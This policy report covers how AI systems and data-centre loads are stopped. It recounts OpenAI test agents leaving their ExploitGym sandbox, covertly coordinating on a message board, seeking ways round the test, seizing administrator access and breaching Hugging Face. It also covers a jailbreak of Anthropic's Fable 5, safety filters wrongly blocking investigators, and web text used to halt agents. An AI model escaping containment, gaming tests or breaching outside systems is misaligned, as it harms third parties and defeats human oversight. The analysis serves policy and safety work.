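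On 16 July, six days before the largest transfer, FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) gave NERC until 31 December to submit mandatory standards. The first set passed its final industry ballot by mid-October. It would apply to computational loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November. PJM said in August that NERC's first set would not include minimum ride-through requirements, which PJM expected in 2027.

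On 16 November, PJM (2026) asked FERC to approve voltage and frequency ride-through duties that would apply to computational loads of 50 MW or more from 16 January 2027. Unlike the Texas rule, the duties would cover existing sites, which would get at least a year to comply. PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of such load. It says compliance would have reduced the effects of the July event. PJM plans to develop limits in early 2027 on how fast sites may change their demand, so an uncoordinated return to the grid remains a hazard for now.

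A 50 MW threshold also leaves a gap because it applies to each site separately. Thirty 49 MW data centres with the same counter could drop 1,470 MW together, about as much as Virginia lost in 2024. Neither PJM's proposal nor NERC's first standards would cover any of them.

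## Agents stopped by their target: OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were, so it could not ask the owner why, as investigators could when data centres in Virginia dropped off the grid. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well they could attack software. They had left their test environment and reached the internet, where they looked for information that might help them pass the test.

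Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July without knowing whose they were. OpenAI could have stopped them at any time but did not begin shutting down the test until 19 July. A day later, it learned that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

### An alert, an outage and a restart

The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to break into a program through one particular flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, 198 of its 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks tended to look for other ways to get a passing score. They also left one another messages on an internal service that OpenAI provided for downloading software. OpenAI had not intended this. Its agents had been doing it since May, and one of its teams noticed some of it that month.

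On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The failure was in that decision, since detection and tracing had both worked.

A week later the agents overloaded the service and it failed. This time responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Early on 8 July agents reached the internet again, and that afternoon they set up a new message board.

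Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had believed the problem was fixed. It had closed the holes it knew about but went on testing a model that had trained while the earlier message board was in use. OpenAI also says its incident response leaders did not recognize the message board's importance at the time, although responders had seen it on 27 June. As at Petro Rabigh in 2017, the restart came before anyone fully understood what had caused the stop.

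| Date (UTC) | Event | Who stopped what |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Alert at OpenAI about an ExploitGym run | Nobody; on-call staff saw no need |
| 5 July | Alert after agents overloaded an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, then resumed tests on 7 July |
| 11 July | Agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers | Nobody |
| Early 12 July | Many agents' runs ended at once | Unexplained |
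| 13 July | Agents copied private code from Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut their network access |
| 19 July, 12.03 pm | Alert about agents inside OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs at 5.37 pm |
| 20 July | The two companies matched their evidence | OpenAI blocked all new ExploitGym runs |
| 23 to 29 July | OpenAI searched for remaining copies of the main model | OpenAI shut down the model and its relatives |

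### How many agents took part

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of test agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who work for the AI risk research organisations METR and Redwood Research, estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 of the agents had used the main message board by 13 July and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to them, about 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

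OpenAI's report names the same two models. According to the report, agents ran code on 41 of the units that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

The figure of 1,200 fits the underlying records. OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that a text search had linked to the message board. The researchers traced a sample of 100 messages to their senders and concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. The figure of 700 is less certain because it depends on what counts as joining in. The researchers also had to rely on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, for most of the reading, and could not rule out that it had misled them. These problems are unlikely to change the order of magnitude of the figures.

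When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90 per cent of them quickly joined the attack. Experiments on groups of agents are a better way to find out why. The agents used their own signals, such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, to avoid interfering with one another's work.

### What Hugging Face could stop

The attack's starting date depends on whether preparation is counted. Hugging Face's technical timeline, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, runs from 2.28 am on 9 July to 2.14 pm on 13 July and covers about 17,600 actions. The first two days were mainly preparation. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, dates the intrusion itself from Saturday 11 July, and OpenAI's report gives the same date.

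Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the company's AI-assisted monitoring with noticing the intrusion "earlier this week" by linking separate signals. In noze's account of the later timeline, however, several security tools had produced signals during the attack, and nobody raised their priority or connected them in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

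Hugging Face cut the agents' network access, closed the flaws they had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. But activity had already fallen early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The researchers don't know why, but it can't have been a deliberate response by OpenAI, which was not yet aware of the attack.

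Hugging Face's halt protected only Hugging Face, because the company had no control over the machines the agents ran on. On 19 July agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Some of them ran on a different model and used keys that earlier agents had left behind. Ending an agent's run therefore doesn't remove everything a later agent might use.

Other companies' halt mechanisms also hindered the defence. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters tripped spuriously, blocking the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model, which it ran on its own machines.

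### Whose agents were they?

The New York Stock Exchange could telephone Knight Capital within minutes because it knew which broker was sending the orders. Hugging Face had no such identification for the agents, and on 16 July it wrote that it did not know which model was behind the attack. The agents had worked partly through an outside company's user account and through a customer's program hosted by Modal, a cloud company. Either company could have blocked the route through its own service, but the agents would still have been running at OpenAI.

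OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruders had reached OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI. Whichever date is right, the two companies were in touch for several days before they realised that the intruders were OpenAI's own agents.

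The connection emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials they had found among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. If Hugging Face had that server name before 20 July, sharing it might have shortened the search.

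The accounts give different impressions of who detected what. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which could suggest that OpenAI caught the attack itself, but it also credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's servers. According to the August report, the alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, and nothing then linked it to Hugging Face.

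Reuters, as quoted by Security Affairs, reported that OpenAI realised its role only after Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July, and that the companies did not discuss the breach until about 20 July. Fortune (2026) likewise concluded that OpenAI apparently did not know of an outside victim until Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" in Reuters' story but did not identify them, according to a copy on the link blog skybrian.

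The August report supports Reuters on the main point, though it records the earlier contact on 17 July. It deserves more weight than the July statement because it is far more detailed and includes facts that embarrass OpenAI, such as the decision of 27 June. According to the report, Hugging Face detected the attack, OpenAI separately detected misbehaviour inside its own network, and identifying the source required both companies' records.

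### Who may now halt a run

OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it had switched off the filters that its public products use to block dangerous cyber activity. A process engineer would call this a bypass and ask what made up for the lost protection. OpenAI relied mainly on isolation, which failed.

In later experiments, OpenAI found that agents could be over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when run with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. The July attack therefore can't show how often agents in ordinary use would behave this way. It is also weak evidence of how hard it would be to halt customers' agents, because OpenAI owned the models, ran the agents and controlled the test environment, whereas a customer's agent may depend on several companies.

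OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings.

The main change is that OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity when they are unsure. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring software, which reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works, to tests and training. The software should notify staff within thirty minutes of finding something worrying. The most serious alerts page responders at any hour, and those responders may end the run. If the teams can't establish within thirty minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

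On 19 July, a monitoring tool raised the alert at 12.03 pm, and responders began stopping the runs more than five and a half hours later. At 2.43 pm, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for that tool. If the new rule had covered the alert, thirty minutes for notification and thirty for checking would have led to a pause by 1.03 pm, 100 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

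The rule will probably cause more unnecessary halts. But pausing a test mainly wastes the developer's computing time and delays its research, which is a small loss compared with shutting down a refinery, so a sensitive threshold makes sense here. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

To halt only some workloads, an operator has to know which ones are running. On 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the main model's family, but they then found another version, which they shut down on 29 July. The company is building a tool to halt tests by type of agent, workload or task. Its revised response plan is meant to specify who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart.

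OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it designed that monitoring after learning what to look for. The new powers also belong to OpenAI's own staff, so another company under attack would still have to work out whose agents were attacking it before it could ask anyone to stop them. That difficulty remained on 23 July, when two members of Congress cited the incident in introducing a bill, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

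### Warning the other targets

In an update of 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that during the Hugging Face incident its agents had also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and that they had entered a few more accounts during other tests. Hugging Face knew that somebody had broken in, but in two of the four accounts the agents only read data, which an account's owner may not notice. OpenAI said it was notifying the services' owners directly.

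A target that hasn't noticed a breach depends on the agent's owner for a warning. Without that warning, it has no reason to close the way in or check what the agent read. Breaches that neither side notices never become public, so the known cases can't show how common such breaches are.

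## Governments that order AI models withdrawn

A government can order a developer to withdraw an AI model before anyone has traced any harm to it. The US Commerce Department did this on 12 June 2026, when it barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Most users got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

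Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

### An evening to comply

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning.

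The accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The written order arrived at 5.21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By about 10 pm, users had lost access to Fable 5.

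The order required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. It applied "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Its legal basis was export control, which normally governs the transfer of sensitive technology. According to the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt.

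Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick intended the nationality rule to halt the models for everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called to say the order would in effect take the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The order was about foreigners, but American users lost access too because Anthropic could obey it only by stopping everyone.

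### Was the halt justified?

US officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use Anthropic's models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details. Both accounts can be true, since officials could name the users they feared without giving evidence that those users could do harm with Fable 5.

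Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known. Anthropic warned that withdrawing models over such findings would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

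Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could produce the one working demonstration of an attack. These are Anthropic's own tests, but outsiders reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders ask every day.

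On that evidence the halt looks like a spurious trip, because the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. But Amazon had got past the safeguards within days of the release, and officials had a broader worry, which the tests don't rule out, that a different jailbreak might have unlocked much more. Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and paused access or fixed the problem.

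The harm done by the halt is hard to measure. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people and apologised for the disruption, but neither of its statements describes what happened to software that customers had connected to the model. Anthropic's other models kept running, so many customers could presumably switch, and nobody had depended on the public version for more than three days. The loss of Mythos 5 may have mattered more, because the halt was meant to keep a hacking tool from adversaries but also took it from defenders. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world.

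### Negotiating a restart

The Commerce Department stopped the models by itself, but restarting them took the approval of several agencies. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that no interagency review had preceded the order and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic then sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's testing body, and the National Security Agency said the changes weren't good enough, an official told Axios. Anthropic made more changes, and the heads of various agencies gradually approved them.

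Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, although it had fewer safeguards. Commerce allowed a list of organisations to use it, and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*, notes that the permission covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. A company can check users against a list of approved organisations, but it can't check the nationality of each member of the public.

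The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and an older model answers those. Anthropic had already set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. To restart, it accepted a more sensitive threshold and more false alarms, which is similar to lowering θ on the escalator's comb switch.

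There is no agreed threshold yet for stopping a model because of a jailbreak. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still requires, and how easily others could find the technique. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right.

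The order also affected companies that hadn't received it. One person told Axios that it amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime". OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Perez reports that the company did so under protest, on the basis of voluntary agreements. An executive order signed earlier in June had explicitly stated that it did not authorise mandatory approval of new models.

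### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July that would give the government a power specifically for ordering AI models withdrawn. The table follows the draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) that Lieu's office published.

| Question | Answer in the draft |
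|---|---|
| Which systems? | Those developed with computing power worth more than $100 million |
| Which companies? | Those that run such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year |
| What must they be able to do? | Stop the model producing output, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down |
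| What triggers an order? | The system sabotages a lawful shutdown, hides something from monitoring, escapes control, or unintentionally kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage |
| Who issues it? | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| What must the company then do? | Carry out the order, preserve the model and its records, notify users and confirm that it has complied |
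| Who reviews it? | The Secretary, if the company asks within 48 hours, and a federal appeals court, if it asks within 60 days |
| What are the penalties? | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaching the emergency-order provisions |
| When may the system restart? | The draft has no rule |

The law applies only to companies that meet all the conditions. It would probably not cover a company that publishes a model for others to download but doesn't host it, or a small firm that runs the downloaded copy. The Secretary could change the definitions by rule every year.

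A company that only just meets the revenue test would owe fines equal to a year's revenue from the technology if it disobeyed the order for 25 days. Asking the Secretary to reconsider doesn't suspend the order, and the request fails if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days.

The definition of escaping control covers any system that, outside testing, pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, and it sets no minimum level of harm. An agent that removed a minor safety restriction without permission could qualify. The main limit is that a withdrawal order must be proportionate to the incident.

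Under the draft bill, the Secretary can act only after determining that an incident "has occurred". The draft mentions credible risk only among the things the Secretary must consider when deciding which capabilities companies need. Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the bill, nevertheless describes it as letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

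Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to both the Fable 5 order and the attack on Hugging Face, but the draft doesn't clearly cover either. A jailbreak that causes no harm doesn't clearly meet any of the triggers. The triggers also exclude events during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were being tested when they left their test environment. A court might decide that they were no longer in the test once they reached the internet, but the draft doesn't say so.

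### Support, criticism and status

Supporters say no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters favoured requiring this capability. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the capability to the brakes that let a car go fast, and expects developers with good controls to win customers in riskier markets. If he is right, many developers would build the controls without a law, and the law would mainly affect the rest.

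The bill would address part of Anthropic's June complaint by providing a statutory process and access to a court. The Secretary would have to report to Congress the reasons for an order, but would not have to give the company the evidence.

Perez supports such emergency powers for governments but criticises the bill for leaving out the servers, chips and power supplies that AI systems run on. The bill also doesn't state the order in which a company should apply the measures. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and that organisations need plans for one. The bill directs the Secretary to consider fallback systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but it doesn't repeat that instruction for emergency orders, where the risk would be most immediate.

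The draft's most serious gap is that it has no rule for returning a withdrawn model to service. The Boeing 737 MAX returned to service under a published list of repairs, but the draft requires no such list, so a company under a Homeland Security order would probably have to negotiate its model's return, as Anthropic did. Perez proposes that orders specify what must change and who decides whether it has changed, and that they expire after a short period unless the government shows again that they are necessary.

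Congress has not passed the bill. It went to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Feldgoise and colleagues still listed it as a proposal on 12 November. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

Several rival measures followed. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for controlling AI agents, according to McEachran. Standards alone would not give anyone the power to shut an agent down. One sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, complained that nobody can verify who built the agents now running in American networks. Hugging Face had the same problem in July. Tom Kean Jr introduced an AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September.

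Feldgoise and colleagues list Kean's bill and Senate bill 5417 among proposals to require kill switches, and note that only some of the proposals would let officials order that a switch be used. Under the others, the company would decide. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on 18 September to advance the creation of an AI kill switch, which suggests that the state did not yet have one.

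### The European and Korean switches

The EU's AI Act divides the power to stop AI systems among several parties. Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which predates today's AI agents, gives that power to many parts of the government at once.

| Provision | Holder | Signal | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, article 14(4)(e) | The person assigned to oversee a high-risk system | That person's judgement | The system that person oversees |
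| EU, article 26(5) | The organisation using a high-risk system | Reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk | That organisation's own use |
| EU, article 93(1)(c) | The European Commission | A need for measures against a general-purpose model | The model's availability in the EU |
| Korea, article 60(3) | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | AI technology and the services that use it |

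Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which emergency patients to treat first, and the system starts ranking heart attacks too low. Article 14 requires the developer to provide a stop button or similar procedure so that a nurse assigned to oversee the system can halt it "in a safe state". Article 26 requires the hospital to suspend its use of the system and inform the supplier and the regulator, but other hospitals may keep using the same system.

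If the fault is in the underlying general-purpose model, the Commission can require its developer to withdraw the model. Translators and programmers who had no problem with it would lose it too. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The nurse has no power to withdraw the model, only a button that the Commission can't press. Perez points out that the law never defines a safe state. For the hospital, a safe state would require another way of ranking patients.

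The duties can also pass to a company less able to carry them out. A firm that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system becomes its legal provider. The company that built the system may still run the model, but its remaining duties are mainly to give the new provider the information and technical access it needs to show compliance.

Korea's article 60 lets any central agency request the "emergency shutdown" of a running system, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. If one agency is slow, another can make the request, but none has a duty to. The science minister may only recommend that companies build the means of shutting down, so an agency could issue a valid request that nobody is able to carry out. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how emergency shutdown could work.

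Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven impose a binding stop requirement. Of these, only the EU's act, Korea's older law and a Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system in operation. The others mostly require stopping a service or a particular use. California's one binding provision, for example, requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the labels on AI-generated content.

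The proportion depends heavily on what Perez counted. Thirteen of the forty are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, and twelve are international texts, technical standards or company policies, most of them voluntary. Seven of the remaining fifteen, all national or regional measures, have a binding stop. Binding stops are therefore less rare in AI legislation than seven in forty, though none of the seven measures sets conditions for a restart.

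### How often something stops a harmful AI system

Perez also studied what happens in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his method. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified the other 1,400 without seeing the other's answers. They excluded incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

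In 972 of these, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. The other 241 divided as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud company | 34 |
| A technical mechanism built into the system | 32 |

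Institutions therefore stopped far more systems than built-in switches did. But the rate of "no stop" is high partly because halts that prevent harm rarely make the news and so rarely enter the database. Some harms were also over before anyone could intervene. When a security robot ran into a child at a shopping mall in 2016, the mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez counted this as "no stop" because the collision had already happened.

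For each of the 972 cases, the models then judged whether a stop had been available. In 340, somebody could have used an existing stop but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing, which Perez classified as legal authority in 506 cases and technology in 126. The balance varied with the type of harm, with authority missing in 83 per cent of the cases involving harmful information but only 20 per cent of those involving physical harm.

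The finding about authority is weaker than it appears from these numbers. Perez instructed the models to classify deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, reasoning that the main thing missing was a duty to take the content down. Both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If all 249 were counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share of the 632 cases would fall from 80 to 41 per cent. That is an extreme assumption, but a reader who thinks platforms can't reliably detect deepfakes would reclassify many of them.

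This question was also hard for the models. In 80 per cent of incidents, they agreed on what had stopped a system, but they agreed on whether a stop had been available in only 60 per cent. Perez rechecked 24 of the more difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed five.

The missing element was technical in 30 of 35 cases involving agentic systems, a category in which Perez includes self-driving cars and patrol robots. Of those 30 cases, 23 involved vehicles or robots and six involved software agents. The result supports better stopping equipment for vehicles and robots, but it is weak evidence about agents that trade, write code or break into servers. Agentic systems were also stopped more often than systems with no autonomy (32 per cent of incidents compared with 18 per cent), though the models classified autonomy less reliably than most other features.

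### What an order has to specify

A government that has the authority to stop an AI system still has to work out which company to order and what to order it to do. Feldgoise and colleagues divide the possible interventions into levels, from chips and data centres up to the software and networks through which AI systems act. They write that whoever issues an order may need to find the source of the incident and the least disruptive remedy, and also establish who controls that remedy, how to reach them and how to verify that it worked.

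The right level of intervention depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, its developer may need only to block an account or a network address. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, several companies may have to act together, and a broader halt may be justified. In June the government knew which model it was worried about and could telephone Anthropic, which controlled it. But Anthropic did not have a less disruptive measure that it could apply that evening. The classifier that eventually did this took over two weeks to develop and approve.

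Perez sets out six places where a company or official might interrupt an AI agent, and what each interruption leaves running.

| Where to intervene | Who usually controls it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its developer | Instructions it has already given |
| The agent's connections to tools and services | The firm using the agent | Attempts through another tool or route |
| The server running the agent's program | That firm or a cloud company | A copy started on another server |
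| The servers running the model | The model's developer | The agent's program and requests already sent |
| The chips | The chip maker or a regulator | Chips that someone already owns, if the only control is on buying them |
| The power supply | An electricity company or data centre | Effects outside the data centre |

Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent starts ordering a million pairs of shoes. The agent's program runs on a rented cloud server, uses a model from an AI developer and pays through a bank. A government order to withdraw the model would cut off the developer's other customers, while payments already sent to the bank could still go through. A better order would require the bank to hold the agent's payments, the retailer to cancel the agent's credentials, the developer to suspend only the agent's account, and the cloud company to stop the server after saving its records. It would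 also have to specify the sequence, because shutting down the server first could destroy the list of suppliers whose orders need cancelling.

None of the binding laws in Perez's survey covers the servers, the chips or the power supply, and none provides for stopping several of these at once. Giving officials power over all of them would create another danger, because an impostor could send a false order. Perez therefore wants companies to verify who issued an order and whether that person has the authority to require the action, using a system that the agent cannot alter.

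## Stopping one AI agent among many

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 without anyone else's cooperation because it controlled the model. Nobody has that kind of control once an agent has handed work to other agents and made deals with other companies' agents.

A hypothetical bakery chain buys flour and cardboard boxes through an orchestrator, an agent that assigns tasks to other agents and collects their results. The orchestrator has three sub-agents. A stock agent forecasts what the shops will need, an ordering agent negotiates and places orders, and a payment agent pays deposits and invoices. They deal with two agents the chain doesn't own, one at a mill and one at a box maker, which quote prices and accept orders.

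One morning the orchestrator misreads a need for 20 tonnes of flour as 200. It instructs the ordering agent to buy ten lots of 20 tonnes and ten times the usual number of boxes. By 9.10 am, when a manager notices, the mill's agent has accepted three lots and the ordering agent is negotiating over the other seven. The payment agent holds an access token, a temporary digital pass, that lets it draw on the chain's bank account until 10 am. A scheduled job will check the stock at noon and reorder anything that looks low.

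### Four ways to stop the purchase

If the manager shuts down the orchestrator, the sub-agents may keep working. In the software built for *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), each agent has its own queue of tasks and messages, and a run ends only when every queue is empty or it reaches a preset limit. In a system like that, the ordering agent would keep bargaining for the remaining seven lots. The noon job could also start a new session. OpenClaw, the open-source agent software tested in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), can run scheduled jobs in sessions separate from the agent's main one.

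Revoking the orchestrator's credentials leaves it running but unable to log in. Sub-agents with their own credentials are unaffected. Tokens already in use may keep working until they expire, because some services check only that a token is genuine and in date. The security company CrowdStrike sells an identity system for agents that is meant to close both gaps by tracking who is behind each request an agent delegates and by revoking access immediately. But if the chain revokes everything at once, the ordering agent can't log in to cancel the three lots.

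The model provider can suspend the chain's account. If all four agents use that provider, none of them can make another decision. A bank transfer that the payment agent has already scheduled still goes out, because ordinary software can send it without a model. The suppliers' agents also keep running on their own accounts. If the mill's terms treat a quote as accepted unless the buyer objects within an hour, the chain will buy more flour by not responding.

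The cloud company that hosts the agents can block their network traffic. This stops the agents from sending orders, but they keep working, and unsent orders may go out when the connection returns.

| Where the stop applies | Delegated tasks | Queued jobs | Live tokens | Accepted orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Sub-agents continue | Noon job may start a new session | Payment agent can pay until 10 am | 60 tonnes still due |
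| Its credentials | Continue if sub-agents have their own | Start, but fail wherever they need the orchestrator's login | May work until they expire | 60 tonnes still due |
| Model provider | Halt at the next decision | Fail, or wait for the service to return | Still valid, with no agent able to use them | 60 tonnes still due |
| Network | Continue behind the block | Run, but can't reach suppliers | Still valid from any other server | 60 tonnes still due, and the agents can't cancel |

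No stop cancels the orders the mill has already accepted, just as canceling a trading firm's open orders does not reverse its completed trades. Only the mill can release the chain from those orders, so calling the mill may be the manager's most useful first step. The manager could then freeze the ordering and payment agents, delete the noon job, and shut down the orchestrator last, since its records show what it delegated.

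*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that stopping distributed work requires reliably tracking every sub-process an agent has started or delegated. The chain can track its own three sub-agents, but it can't see whether the mill's agent has already booked a lorry through a haulier's agent.

The mill can also protect itself by refusing the chain's messages, as Hugging Face did when it cut off OpenAI's agents, but it has little power to halt the chain's agents. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) tested whether a website could halt a harmful agent by placing text on its pages for the agent to read. Some texts often worked, but success varied greatly between models. These texts also halted agents doing legitimate work. With one model, such agents completed 78.66 per cent of their tasks without stop text, and at most 22 per cent with any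 of the more effective texts. The experiment ensured that each agent saw the text, which a real website can't do.

### Wrong halts in a large population

If 10,000 agents interact, and each has a monitor that wrongly halts it once every 10,000 days (about 27 years), there will be an average of one wrong halt a day.

Now suppose each halt causes an average of 0.9 more halts. For instance, when the mill's agent halts, the bakery's ordering agent keeps repeating its unanswered request until its own monitor treats the repetition as a fault and halts it. The total is then 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten halts a day, by the formula used earlier for power lines. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes "agent exit risks" among the dangers to a whole system.

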